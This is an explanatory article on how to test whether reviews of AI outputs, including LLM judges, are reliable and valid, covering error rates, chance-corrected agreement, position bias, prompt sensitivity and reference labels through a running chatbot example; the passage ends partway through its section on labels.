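# How to establish that a review of AI outputs is reliable and credible

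## What a review procedure is and how its errors reach the verdict

A review of AI outputs is a process for deciding whether to accept what an AI model has produced. The outputs may be answers to customers, software or summaries of documents, and the reviewers may be people, other models or automatic tests. Companies and public bodies use such reviews to choose which outputs reach the people they serve. Researchers use them to measure how good a model is, and the percentage in a published comparison is often the share of outputs that a reviewer accepted. Reviewers make mistakes, so anyone who relies on the result has reason to ask how good the review was. Evaluating an evaluation in this way is called "meta-evaluation". Michael Scriven, in *Meta-Evaluation Revisited* (2009), traces the term to a report he wrote for the Urban Institute shortly before his first article on the subject in 1969.

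In an opinion piece for the Hindustan Times, the software engineer Spurthi Tallam describes a case that will serve as an example throughout. A public-service chatbot explaining who qualifies for a government scheme states the eligibility rules correctly but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the rules are accurate, while another fails it because a citizen who followed it would apply too late.

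Suppose the office behind the chatbot must pass or fail 1,000 such answers. Its review procedure is everything that turns those answers into verdicts: the reviewers, their instructions, the rule for combining their judgements when they differ, and the report that goes to the decision-maker. In Tallam's case, both reviewers may have read carefully. Hiring better reviewers would not fix the problem, because the instructions never specified whether an answer has to be accurate or has to get the citizen through the application.

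### Reliability, validity and credibility

A review is reliable if repeating it on the same output under equivalent conditions gives the same verdict. It is valid if the verdict reflects the quality the review is meant to judge. It is credible if people outside the review can check evidence that it is reliable and valid.

Reliability does not guarantee validity. Tallam points out that five reviewers who share a misunderstanding will consistently agree with each other and all be wrong. An LLM judge (a language model used as a reviewer) can also be consistent and wrong. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an experiment in which two small judges gave highly repeatable results that correlated only weakly with a human panel's ratings.

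Automatic tests are an extreme case, since a well-built test should return the same verdict every time. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark on which AI agents repair real faults in open-source software and tests decide whether each repair worked. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) (a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a program), four maintainers from three of the software projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. Even after METR allowed for noise in their decisions, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that had passed the tests, for reasons ranging from poor style to a failure to solve the original problem. Whether this counts against the tests depends on what a pass is taken to mean. A pass is better evidence that a patch behaves as the tests require than that a project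 could use it. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and could not revise their work after feedback, and METR does not claim that they were incapable of doing better.

A valid review may still lack credibility, and Scriven lists the two separately on his checklist for judging evaluations. If the office's two most experienced officials read all 1,000 answers, get nearly every verdict right and hand over a single percentage, an auditor cannot tell their work from a careless review that happened to produce the same figure. Readers of much published research face the same problem. Tallam cites an analysis of 284 papers on the evaluation of long generated texts, in which more than half of the papers did not report whether their human reviewers agreed and fewer than a third explained how they resolved disagreements. Some of those reviews were presumably good, but a reader cannot tell which.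 In the United States, NIST's *Measure*, part of the national standards institute's guidance on AI risk, treats written records of methods and test materials as the foundation of a valid and reliable measurement.

### Two error rates

A pass-or-fail review can err by passing a faulty output or rejecting a sound one. The catch rate, q0, is the share of faulty outputs that the review rejects, and the true-pass rate, q1, is the share of sound outputs that it passes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses these symbols, along with the statistical terms specificity for q0 and sensitivity for q1. Papers that count a faulty output, rather than a sound one, as the "positive" result swap the two terms.

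Youden's J combines the two rates:

J = q0 + q1 − 1

A perfect reviewer has a J of 1. A reviewer who passes everything has q1 = 1 and q0 = 0, so J is 0. J is also 0 for a reviewer who rejects everything or tosses a coin. A negative J means that the verdicts are wrong more often than chance. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy* that reversing such verdicts would help.

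The simpler measure, the share of verdicts that are correct, can mislead badly when faults are rare. If 100 of the 1,000 chatbot answers are faulty, an official who passes every one without reading it is right 90% of the time. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found that LLM judges came fairly close to this. It had 14 models judge feedback that models had written on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, and compared the verdicts with human labels for the feedback from six of the models. Most judges recognised over 96% of the sound feedback but typically under 25% of the faulty feedback. Their overall accuracy was still high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was faulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best catch rate, 53.5%, but also the lowest true-pass rate, 83.8%.

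None of those judges is newer than mid-2025, and later models may do better, but the imbalance has not disappeared. *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how well language models respect human rights, reports that three of its judges (Grok, Gemini and Fanar) missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers. Fanar missed about twenty violations for each false alarm under one prompt, and about five when the prompt contained worked examples. These ratios compare counts, so they depend partly on how many violations the test set contained, and another judge in the same study erred in the opposite direction. But the change from twenty to five came from the prompt alone. The two error rates therefore describe a whole review procedure, and any report of them needs to include the prompt as well as the model.

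The choice between two reviewers can depend on which measure is used. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 outputs, 83 of which broke a safety rule. Judge A caught 63 of the 83 and wrongly flagged 133 acceptable outputs. Judge B caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. Judge B was right more often overall, 90% of the time against 85%, but Judge A had the higher J, 0.61 against 0.49, and Collot and colleagues prefer it for comparing models. The choice is less clear for deciding what to release, because J gives the two error rates equal weight. An office that loses a lot from each false rejection and little from each missed fault could reasonably choose Judge B.

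### What the errors do to a batch

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 chatbot answers are faulty and that the office's review has a catch rate of 0.6. The review rejects 60 of the faulty answers, and the other 40 go out to citizens. If the office switched to a model that makes half as many faults, 50 answers would be faulty and 20 would get through. If it kept the model and raised the catch rate to 0.8, 20 would also get through.

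The two remedies work equally well because the number of faulty answers that pass is a product:

faulty answers passed = answers in the batch × share that are faulty × (1 − q0)

The share of outputs that are faulty and pass review is the model's fault rate multiplied by the share of faulty outputs that the review misses. Halving either one halves the result, so in this sense the review matters as much as the model, though one may be easier to improve than the other.

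To account for false rejections, the table adds a true-pass rate of 0.9 to the example. It also adds a fourth case, in which the office raises the catch rate just by telling its reviewers to reject whenever they are in doubt, which lowers the true-pass rate to 0.8.

| Case | Faulty answers in batch | q0 | q1 | Faulty answers passed | Sound answers rejected | Faulty share of passed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
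| Starting point | 100 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 40 | 90 | 4.7% |
| Better model | 50 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 20 | 95 | 2.3% |
| Better review | 100 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 20 | 90 | 2.4% |
| Stricter review | 100 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 20 | 180 | 2.7% |

The better model and the better review let the same number of faults through, but the better model has a small advantage in the number of sound answers the office can send out, 855 against 810. With the stricter review, staff must recheck or rewrite 180 answers that had nothing wrong with them.

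Even experts make false rejections on this scale. METR also gave its maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. If the original merge is the correct verdict, their true-pass rate was 0.68. Part of the shortfall may come from the artificial setting, since the issues were old and the maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks. METR notes that the maintainers' decisions are somewhat subjective, and it scales its other results by the 68% figure to allow for that noise.

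### Why the result does not reveal the error

The arithmetic so far assumed that someone knew 100 answers to be faulty. The office does not know this. It knows only what the review reports, and at the starting point the review passes 810 sound answers and 40 faulty ones, 850 in all. The office reads off a fault rate of 15% when the true rate is 10%. If θ is the true share of sound outputs, the share that the review passes is

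p = θ × q1 + (1 − θ) × (1 − q0)

and a reader who sees only p cannot work back to θ without knowing the two error rates.

The distortion also affects comparisons between models. The review passes 875 of the better model's answers, so the reported fault rate falls from 15% to 12.5%, an improvement of 2.5 points when the true improvement is five. Collot and colleagues show that a judge with the same error rates on two models multiplies the true difference between them by J, which is 0.5 here. The review can also overrate a model. Lee and colleagues derive the point at which the error changes direction. For this review it is 80% sound answers, where the two kinds of mistake cancel out and the score is correct. Below that point the score is too high, so a model with only 50% sound answers would score 65%.

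When a judge's error rates differ between two models, its verdicts can rank them in the wrong order. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had LLM judges grade two models on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. But the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 17.3 points behind), and those of a second judge put it 11.5 points behind. The intervals reflect chance variation in the sample and in the judge's runs, so they did not show that the ranking was wrong. Fiedler could see the mistake because he had the correct answers, which most users of a review do not have.

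Both judges were much worse at telling right from wrong in Gemma's answers (a J of 0.09 and 0.18) than in Qwen's (0.38 and 0.53), and their catch rate for Gemma was especially low. Here, the more accurate model was harder to review. If that is common, it also weakens the case for buying a better model without improving the review, because halving the faults halves the number that get past review only if the remaining faults are no harder to spot. One subject and two judges are too few to show how common this is. The judges did better in mathematics, but they still made a near-tie look like a deficit of about four points for Gemma.

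Statistical methods can correct for a reviewer's errors if someone has measured them, but Fiedler describes reporting raw scores, with no correction or uncertainty interval, as common practice. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states that most existing pipelines either treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or adjust them by rule of thumb. Lee and colleagues conclude that some reported improvements in models may be judging errors. Such errors can also make a model look worse than it is. On its *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, for agents that try to reproduce the results of scientific papers, Princeton HAL declared the benchmark solved after Claude Opus 4.5 was run with different supporting software and a few grading errors were corrected by hand. Most of the change may have come from the software, but some of the model's apparent failures were grading errors.

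### Whether a very good model needs review

All this may matter less as models improve. If only 10 of the 1,000 chatbot answers were faulty, the review at the starting point would catch 6 of them and reject 99 sound answers, and an office might reasonably decide that the effort was not worthwhile.

But the office would have to know that the number was 10, and "very good" is itself the verdict of some earlier review. Suppose a judge passes 96% of correct answers and catches 25% of wrong ones, which is close to what Jain and colleagues found to be typical. It would pass about 95% of the answers from a model that gets 5% wrong, and about 91% of the answers from a model that gets 25% wrong. Someone who saw only the 91% might well call the second model very good and stop checking it.

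The objection does hold where users soon notice the faults and the faults do little harm before then. If the chatbot gives a broken web link, the first citizen to click on it finds out, and a complaint costs the office less than a reviewer would. But a citizen learns of the missing deadline only after the date has passed, if at all, and may never connect the lost application with the chatbot's answer. The office can therefore infer very little from an absence of complaints about deadlines.

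## Whether the review gives the same verdict twice

Reliability is the easiest property of a review to test, because the test doesn't require knowing the correct verdicts. The office reviews some of its 1,000 chatbot answers again, changing one thing that should make no difference, and counts how many verdicts change. It can ask the same reviewer a second time, use a different reviewer, show the material in another order, or reword the instructions.

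### The same reviewer again

Test-retest reliability is the agreement between one reviewer's repeated verdicts. A human reviewer can't be retested until they have forgotten the first round. An LLM judge normally keeps no memory between requests, so it can be retested immediately. Its verdict may still differ, because a language model picks its words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At 0 the model should always pick the most likely word, and at 1, a common default, it sometimes picks less likely ones.

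A review that takes only one verdict per output can't show whether the verdict would change on a second run. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty objected to this practice in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (2024). They repeated evaluations with different random seeds (the numbers that start the random draws) and found low reliability on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, even though accuracy was high.

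In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare the same pair of answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. A question's flip rate is the share of its 50 verdicts that differ from the most common one. The flip rate averaged 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, but the medians were only 4% and 6%. On most questions the judges nearly always gave the same verdict, but each judge had a flip rate above 20% on eight of the 29. The highest was 56%, on a reasoning question, which is possible because the judges could also declare a tie. Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality, so verdicts would probably flip less on pairs with a clear winner. The trials also randomized the order of the two answers, so some flips may come from the order rather than from the models' random choice of words.

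If a pass-or-fail verdict differs from its usual value 14% of the time, two runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.14 × 0.86, or 24%, because either run can be the one that differs. Yagubyan takes the average to mean that about one verdict in seven would change on a second run, which is too low.

If all 1,000 verdicts were this unstable, two runs would disagree on about 240 answers. Most of the changes would cancel out, so the number of passes would typically differ by only a dozen or so. That is consistent enough for a manager who wants the overall pass rate, but not for an office that uses each verdict to decide whether to send an answer.

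One remedy is to run the judge several times and take the majority verdict. In Yagubyan's data, a single run matched the 50-run majority 86.6% of the time. It took about three runs to reach 90% and 11 to reach 95%. On the 15 least stable questions, it took 15 runs to reach 90%, and 50 runs were too few to reach 95%. Yagubyan calls departures from the majority "incorrect", but the majority is only the verdict the judge gives most often, and nobody checked whether it was right.

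Another remedy is to set the temperature to 0, which cut the average flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on seven of the 29 questions, and on one of them half the time. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the provider's computers, which process requests in batches and round numbers in slightly different ways.

*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) compared the two remedies. Three judge models with publicly available weights each assessed whether machine-written summaries were consistent with the original article, in three separate runs. The table gives their balanced accuracy, the average of the catch rate and the true-pass rate.

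| Judge | One run (mean ± standard deviation) | Majority of three runs | No random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% ± 2.1 | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% ± 0.5 | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 79.4% ± 0.3 | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that removing a judge's randomness by setting its temperature to 0 makes it less accurate. Their evidence for this is weak, because the losses of 0.2 to 0.7 points are no larger than the ordinary variation between runs. They have better evidence that a majority vote improves accuracy, by 1.2 to 2.5 points. An office that can run the judge three times therefore has some reason to prefer voting to a temperature of 0, which makes the judge repeat its verdict without making that verdict more accurate.

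### Another reviewer, and agreement by chance

The simplest way to compare two reviewers of the same outputs is raw agreement, the share of outputs on which they give the same verdict. Suppose two officials each pass 850 of the 1,000 chatbot answers. They both pass 775, both fail 75 and disagree on the other 150, so their raw agreement is 85%. Chance could account for much of this, because two officials who each passed 85% of the answers at random, without reading any, would still agree on 74.5% of them (0.85² + 0.15²).

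Cohen's kappa allows for this. If po is the observed agreement and pe is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (po − pe) / (1 − pe)

The denominator is the room that chance leaves for real agreement, and kappa is the part of it that the reviewers fill. It is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would have them do. For the two officials it is (0.85 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or 0.41. The value depends heavily on how many labels there are and how evenly the reviewers use them:

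| Agreement expected by chance | A case in which it arises | Kappa when raw agreement is 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Three labels, equally common | 0.78 |
| 1/2 | Two labels, equally common | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | Two labels, one of them used about 89% of the time | 0.25 |

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement. It is 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha can handle more than two reviewers and missing verdicts, and it can count some disagreements as worse than others. On a five-point scale, for example, scores of 4 and 5 can count as a smaller disagreement than scores of 1 and 5. For two reviewers and unordered labels, alpha and kappa are usually almost equal.

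Alpha can also measure how consistent one judge is across repeated runs, with each run counted as a separate reviewer. Haldar and Hockenmaier found values of 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3 on the summaries, against a commonly accepted threshold of 0.8. The values were lower on MT-Bench, at 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56. In that benchmark, the judge reads two chatbots' conversations with a user and picks the better one or declares a tie. Even Qwen 3, the most stable judge, gave the same verdict in all three runs on 61.3% of the pairs.

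People do not agree well on this material either, with an alpha of 0.48 between them on MT-Bench. On SummEval, a collection of summaries each rated by three experts and five crowd workers, the experts reached 0.80 on whether a summary was factually consistent with the article but only 0.40 on whether it was relevant. Agreement between the experts and the crowd workers was at most 0.25 on every criterion. Haldar and Hockenmaier suggest that such criteria may be poorly defined, in which case both people and models will disagree, as the two reviewers did over the missing deadline.

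None of these benchmarks records whether the human raters would repeat their own verdicts. Haldar and Hockenmaier recommend collecting that information because it would give a realistic upper limit for what to expect from an LLM judge.

### How much of a large gap is due to chance

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured the gap between raw agreement and kappa on a much larger scale. In March and April 2026 they tested 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks, in 118 runs that produced about 541,000 judgements. The benchmarks were MT-Bench (2,391 pairs labelled by human preference), JudgeBench (350 pairs labelled for objective correctness) and RewardBench (2,981 pairs of a good and a worse response). On every benchmark, every judge's kappa was lower than its raw agreement with the labels.

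| Benchmark | Kappa, lowest to highest judge | Average gap between raw agreement and kappa |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.38 to 0.51 | 39 points |
| JudgeBench | 0.27 to 0.88 | 24 points |
| RewardBench | 0.62 to 0.90 | 10 points |

The figures Norman and colleagues give for MT-Bench are inconsistent. They write that a judge with 85% agreement has a kappa of about 0.48, and they attribute the difference to chance agreement of about one third. With chance agreement at 1/3, raw agreement of 85% gives a kappa of 0.78, as in the table above. A kappa of 0.48 implies raw agreement of only 65% (0.48 × 2/3 + 1/3).

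The missing 20 points come mainly from ties. Norman and colleagues follow the usual practice on MT-Bench and exclude pairs that people called ties from the raw figure, but their kappa includes those pairs. Suppose that people call a fifth of the pairs ties and divide the rest evenly between the two answers, while the judge never declares a tie and picks each answer half the time. If the judge is right on 85% of the pairs that have a winner, it is right on 68% of all pairs. Chance agreement is 40%, and kappa is 0.47. In this example, counting the ties lowers the figure by 17 points, and correcting for chance lowers it by another 21. With chance agreement at 1/3, the split is 20 and 17. Norman and colleagues do not report raw agreement with the ties included, so the exact division is unknown, but roughly half of the gap seems unrelated to chance.

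Haldar and Hockenmaier got similar results when they scored judges on a subset of MT-Bench with a tie as one of the three possible labels. GPT-4 matched the majority of the human raters 67% of the time, and Qwen 3 did so 72% of the time. They used different judges and fewer pairs, but the figures are much closer to 65% than to 85%.

The gap between raw agreement and kappa also varies across benchmarks in a way that chance cannot explain. Correcting for chance lowers raw agreement by pe(1 − po)/(1 − pe), where po is raw agreement and pe is the agreement expected by chance. At 85% agreement, the correction is 7.5 points with three equally common labels and 15 points with two. If chance explained the whole gap, MT-Bench, which has three labels, would have a smaller gap than a two-label benchmark with the same raw agreement. Norman and colleagues claim the opposite, that balanced three-way labels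 raise chance agreement. On RewardBench, where every pair has a winner, chance does account for most of the gap. GPT-4o agreed with the labels 88.3% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.77 if chance agreement is 1/2, close to the reported 0.75.

The advice to report kappa alongside raw agreement still holds. The results are also a reason to state what was done with ties and any other outputs left out of the count. If the office measured agreement between its officials only on answers that neither had marked "unsure", it would leave out the hardest cases.

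Kappa can also mislead when nearly every item has the same correct label. Norman and colleagues ran into an extreme case with RewardBench. The standard way of loading it puts the good response first in every pair, so the correct label is always "first". A judge's agreement with the labels is then how often it picks the first response, and chance agreement is the same figure, so kappa is zero even for a judge that is nearly always right. When they shuffled the positions, kappa rose to between 0.62 and 0.90. An office whose chatbot is almost always right will have a milder version of this problem, because a few disagreements among hundreds of passes can pull kappa close to zero. Reporting the full counts (both pass, both fail, and each kind of split) avoids it.

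#### Rankings that depend on the benchmark

The choice of benchmark also changed which judge looked best. Of the 21 judges, 11 moved by at least four places between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while Minimax M2.7 went from 17th to 5th. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top three in all three rankings.

Some of this movement is probably noise. The judges' kappas on MT-Bench span only 0.14, and neighbouring judges are less than 0.01 apart on average. With 2,391 pairs, each judge's kappa has a standard error of about 0.015, by a rough calculation, so chance could explain the order of many judges on MT-Bench. Llama 3.3's fall is too large to dismiss as noise, since it agreed with only 66% of JudgeBench's labels, where guessing would give about 50%. MT-Bench also shows little of the progress between generations of models. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4,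 kappa rose from 0.31 to 0.49 to 0.61 on JudgeBench but stayed close to 0.45 on MT-Bench. A judge may do well at matching people's preferences but badly at recognising objectively correct answers, or the reverse.

### The same material in another order

A reviewer who compares two answers should pick the same one whichever comes first. The test is to show every pair twice, with the answers swapped, and count the pairs on which the verdict changes. Norman and colleagues did this with 17 judges. On average, the swap changed 10% of the verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, where the pairs are harder. For GPT-4o-mini, it changed 13% on MT-Bench and 38% on JudgeBench. Strong judges can be nearly unaffected by the order. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed only about 4% of their verdicts on MT-Bench and 2% on JudgeBench.

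Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability of all the judges on MT-Bench, at 0.992, yet swapping the order of the answers changed 19% of its verdicts there and 37% on JudgeBench. Repeating the review with the answers in the same order cannot reveal this problem, because a judge that favours one position will make the same mistake each time. Norman and colleagues call this combination of high reliability and position bias the consistency-bias paradox. They found a milder case in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had a test-retest reliability of 0.988.

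They measure the lean as position bias, which is how far the share of verdicts for the first answer is from 0.5 when the judge sees every pair in both orders. Qwen 3 8B had the highest value, 0.192, which seems inconsistent with this definition. If there are no ties, a pair whose verdict stays the same after the swap gives one win to each position, so the bias can be at most half the share of verdicts that change. For Qwen 3 8B on MT-Bench, this limit would be about 0.095. Ties or a different scaling may explain the difference. The share of changed verdicts is easier to interpret and is enough to show the problem.

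A low position bias score can also hide unstable verdicts. Minimax M2.7 scored only 0.020, but swapping the order of the answers changed 18% of its verdicts, almost as many as for Qwen 3 8B. The changes went in both directions and cancelled out in the average. Some were probably ordinary variation between runs, since the model's test-retest reliability was 0.888, among the lowest in the study. To separate the effect of order from this variation, an office has to repeat each order several times.

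Yagubyan also reports a bias towards the first position, because "response A" won on 21 of the 29 questions when GPT-4o-mini was the judge. This evidence is weak because the order was random across trials and response A always came from GPT-4o-mini itself. The result could equally reflect a judge's preference for its own outputs, as Yagubyan acknowledges.

Norman and colleagues also looked for a bias towards longer answers and found almost none. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They used a single set of instructions and do not claim that the bias has disappeared in general. They also switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning where they could, so judges that reason before answering may behave differently on any of these tests.

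The chatbot office passes or fails one answer at a time, so it has no pairs to swap, but it can still shuffle the batch. An official who has just read ten excellent answers may judge an average one more harshly, and anyone may be less careful at the end of a long day. If the same answer gets a different verdict when it comes late in the batch than when it comes early, the order is affecting the review.

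### The same instructions in other words

Two sets of instructions that mean the same thing should lead to the same verdicts. Yagubyan wrote a second version of the judging prompt, with a different opening and step-by-step directions, and ran each version 20 times on ten of the questions with each of two judges. The majority verdict changed in five of the 20 comparisons. Yagubyan's other data suggest that repeating the 20 runs with the same prompt would change the majority in only about one of the 20. The wording therefore probably caused most of the changes, so a reliability figure, like the two error rates, applies only to the prompt used to measure it.

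The wording and layout of the outputs can also affect the verdict. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, has published free software for testing this, which Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Judge Reliability Harness*. The software uses a language model to write variants of an output that should get the same verdict, such as paraphrases, longer or shorter versions with the same content, and versions with extra blank lines, spaces or indentation. It also submits unchanged copies to check whether the judge gives the same verdict again. To check that the judge notices real changes, it writes other variants that should get a different verdict. People can accept, edit or reject each variant before the test.

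Dev and colleagues tried the software on four judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. None did well throughout. Averaged over the tests, the judges gave the expected verdict 63% to 79% of the time on FORTRESS, a benchmark about misuse that threatens public safety, and 60% to 74% on HarmBench, which covers harmful content. On PERSUADE, a set of school essays scored from 1 to 6, they did so only 37% to 53% of the time. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest average on both safety benchmarks and was by far the cheapest, so price was a poor guide to reliability.

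They conclude that changes of layout disturb judges more than paraphrases do. The scores do not establish this, because the software compares each verdict with an expected label rather than with the judge's verdict on the original text. A judge that gave every version of an essay the same wrong score would be perfectly stable but still fail. On PERSUADE, the judges matched the expected score on only 37.5% of unchanged copies and 35% to 52.5% of copies with altered layouts, so the layout changes can hardly explain the failures. On the six-point scale, even a near miss counts as a failure. On HarmBench, the judges did worse with altered layouts than with unchanged copies, but on FORTRESS they did worse with paraphrases than with any change of layout.

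The samples were also small. Dev and colleagues started from ten outputs for each of these three benchmarks and call their results preliminary. For a fourth benchmark, they edited 16 records of AI agents at work so that the agent broke a rule. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet 4.5 for this benchmark, recognised 11 of the 16 violations, and the other three judges recognised 14. The software is more useful for testing an office's own judge on its own material than for drawing general conclusions about judges.

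#### Separating the wording from the outputs

When a score changes after someone rewrites the prompt, the new wording may have made the judge stricter, or it may have made the judge worse at telling good outputs from bad ones. A table of agreement rates cannot separate these explanations. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, approach the problem with a method from educational testing, where item response theory separates the ability of a student from the difficulty of a question. They treat each output as having a hidden quality, t, and each wording of the prompt as an instrument that turns quality into a score:

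P(score is at least k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(t − bk)))

Here the threshold bk is the quality at which an output has an even chance of scoring k or more, and a measures how sharply the wording separates outputs above and below that threshold. Each wording has its own a and bk, but an output's quality t is the same under every wording. Suppose a is 2 and the threshold for a score of 4 is 0.5. An output of quality 0.5 then has a 50% chance of scoring at least 4. If a new wording raises the threshold to 1 and leaves a at 2, the chance falls to 27%. In the model, this drop is due to the wording, because the output has not changed.

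Choi and colleagues made three small changes to each prompt: typing errors, extra line breaks and synonyms. They calculated two figures for each judge and criterion. Prompt consistency measures how much the spread of quality within each score varies between versions of the prompt, and they accept values below 0.1. Marginal reliability is the share of variation in estimated quality that comes from differences between outputs rather than uncertainty in the estimates, and they accept values above 0.7.

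The two figures can reveal different faults. When a Gemini 2.5 model rated summaries for relevance, its marginal reliability was high (0.91) but its prompt consistency was poor (0.25), so the instructions need attention. When it rated factual consistency, the prompt's wording made little difference (0.07) but marginal reliability was only 0.55, so rewriting the prompt is unlikely to help much. On TopicalChat, a set of dialogues, only two of 35 combinations of judge and criterion met both of the limits set by Choi and colleagues. Those limits are conventions, and an office might reasonably choose others.

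The first stage estimates hidden quality entirely from the judge's own scores, so a judge that consistently scores outputs by length rather than quality could pass both tests. Choi and colleagues therefore add a second stage, only for judges that pass the first, which compares the estimates with human ratings.

### A minimum set of tests

Norman and colleagues turn their findings into five steps for anyone about to use an LLM judge:

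1. Report kappa or alpha alongside raw agreement, and treat the chance-corrected figure as the main result.
2. Judge every pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Repeat the evaluation at least three times at temperature 0, with caching off so that the system cannot return a stored answer.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
5. If test-retest reliability is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

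The list takes little work to follow and would have revealed the problems with Qwen 3 8B. It would not have revealed the order effects in Minimax M2.7, whose position bias was well under the limit, so the second step should include the share of verdicts that change with the order. The third step tests the judge at temperature 0, which is weak evidence of how it will behave at temperature 1. No step tests whether rewording the instructions changes the verdicts. The office would also want to run the tests on its own chatbot answers, because the results varied so much between benchmarks.

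All of these tests produce averages, but the office also has to decide whether to trust the verdict on a particular answer. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, estimate the risk that a panel of LLM judges has reached the wrong majority verdict on a single item. Their method needs no correct answers. It combines three warning signs: how unclear the panel's overall preference is, how uncertain each judge is or how far it departs from what the other judges' responses would predict, and how much the verdict depends on conditions such as the order of the answers or the strictness of the instructions. Each sign becomes a percentile between 0 and 1, and the risk score is

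risk = 1 − [(1 − u)(1 − c)(1 − s)]^(1/3)

where u, c and s are the three percentiles. One strong warning counts for more than it would in a simple average. Percentiles of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 give a risk of 0.71, while their average is 0.63.

The office could accept the low-risk verdicts and send the others to an official. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, the panel's majority was wrong 23% of the time overall but 6.2% in the half with the lowest risk scores. The best of four simpler methods, which look only at how uncertain or divided the judges are, had a 7.9% error rate in its lowest-risk half. On HaluEval, a test of whether judges notice invented facts, the improvement over the best simpler method was negligible (7.9% against 8.1%). Much of the benefit therefore comes from sorting the verdicts by uncertainty, while the additional signs add a smaller and less certain amount.

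### Why a stable review can still be wrong

If a review gives the same output different verdicts on two runs, at least one of them is wrong. If the verdict on an output differs from its usual value in 14% of runs, then at least 14% of runs give the wrong verdict, whichever verdict is correct. Instability therefore sets a minimum error rate, so a review's individual verdicts can't be valid unless the review is reliable. A reliable review can still give the same wrong verdict every time.

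Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small judges, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, score 300 answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. The first judge gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and the second did so for 92.3%. But their scores correlated only weakly with the average ratings of nine people (0.28 and 0.34), and were too high by 23 and 10 points on average. A user who looked only at the repeated scores would not have discovered this. The nine people agreed closely with each other, so noise in their ratings is unlikely to explain the mismatch. The answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, and stronger judges may do much better.

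More runs would not help, because a majority vote removes only the random part of a judge's errors. Agreement under varied conditions does not guarantee a correct verdict either. Ba and colleagues tested their method on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. In the half of the verdicts that looked safest, the panel's majority still disagreed with the human preference 19.5% of the time. Some of those cases may reflect faults in the human labels, but little in the panel's verdicts indicated which ones.

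If the chatbot office's instructions never mention deadlines, both officials could pass the answer with the missing deadline every time, in any order and under any equivalent wording. All four tests would then give a perfect result for that answer.

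## Where the right answers come from

Showing that both officials were wrong about the missing deadline requires a correct verdict to compare theirs with. A reference label is the verdict that a tester treats as correct. Outputs that have both a reference label and a reviewer's verdict form a calibration set. The office can use this set to calculate its reviewers' catch rate and true-pass rate, but wrong labels can make those rates inaccurate.

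The right answers, or labels, come from four main sources. A mathematics problem may have an exact answer, which a program can look up in a key. An automatic test can run software and check what it does. Most chatbot answers cannot be checked in either way, so the tester has to ask experts for a consensus or ask users which answer they prefer.

*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) distinguishes two uses of human labels. In the first, a correct label exists and human labels are the best available substitute for it, so they can be wrong. In the second, the aim is to satisfy people, so their preferences are the standard. If the office wants to know whether citizens like the chatbot's tone, citizens' votes answer the question. Those votes are weak evidence that the chatbot states the eligibility rules correctly, because citizens ask it about rules they don't know.

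### What a few wrong labels do

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 chatbot answers are faulty, and that an expert mislabels 5% of the faulty answers and 5% of the sound ones.

| True state | Labelled faulty | Labelled sound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 faulty answers | 95 | 5 |
| 900 sound answers | 45 | 855 |

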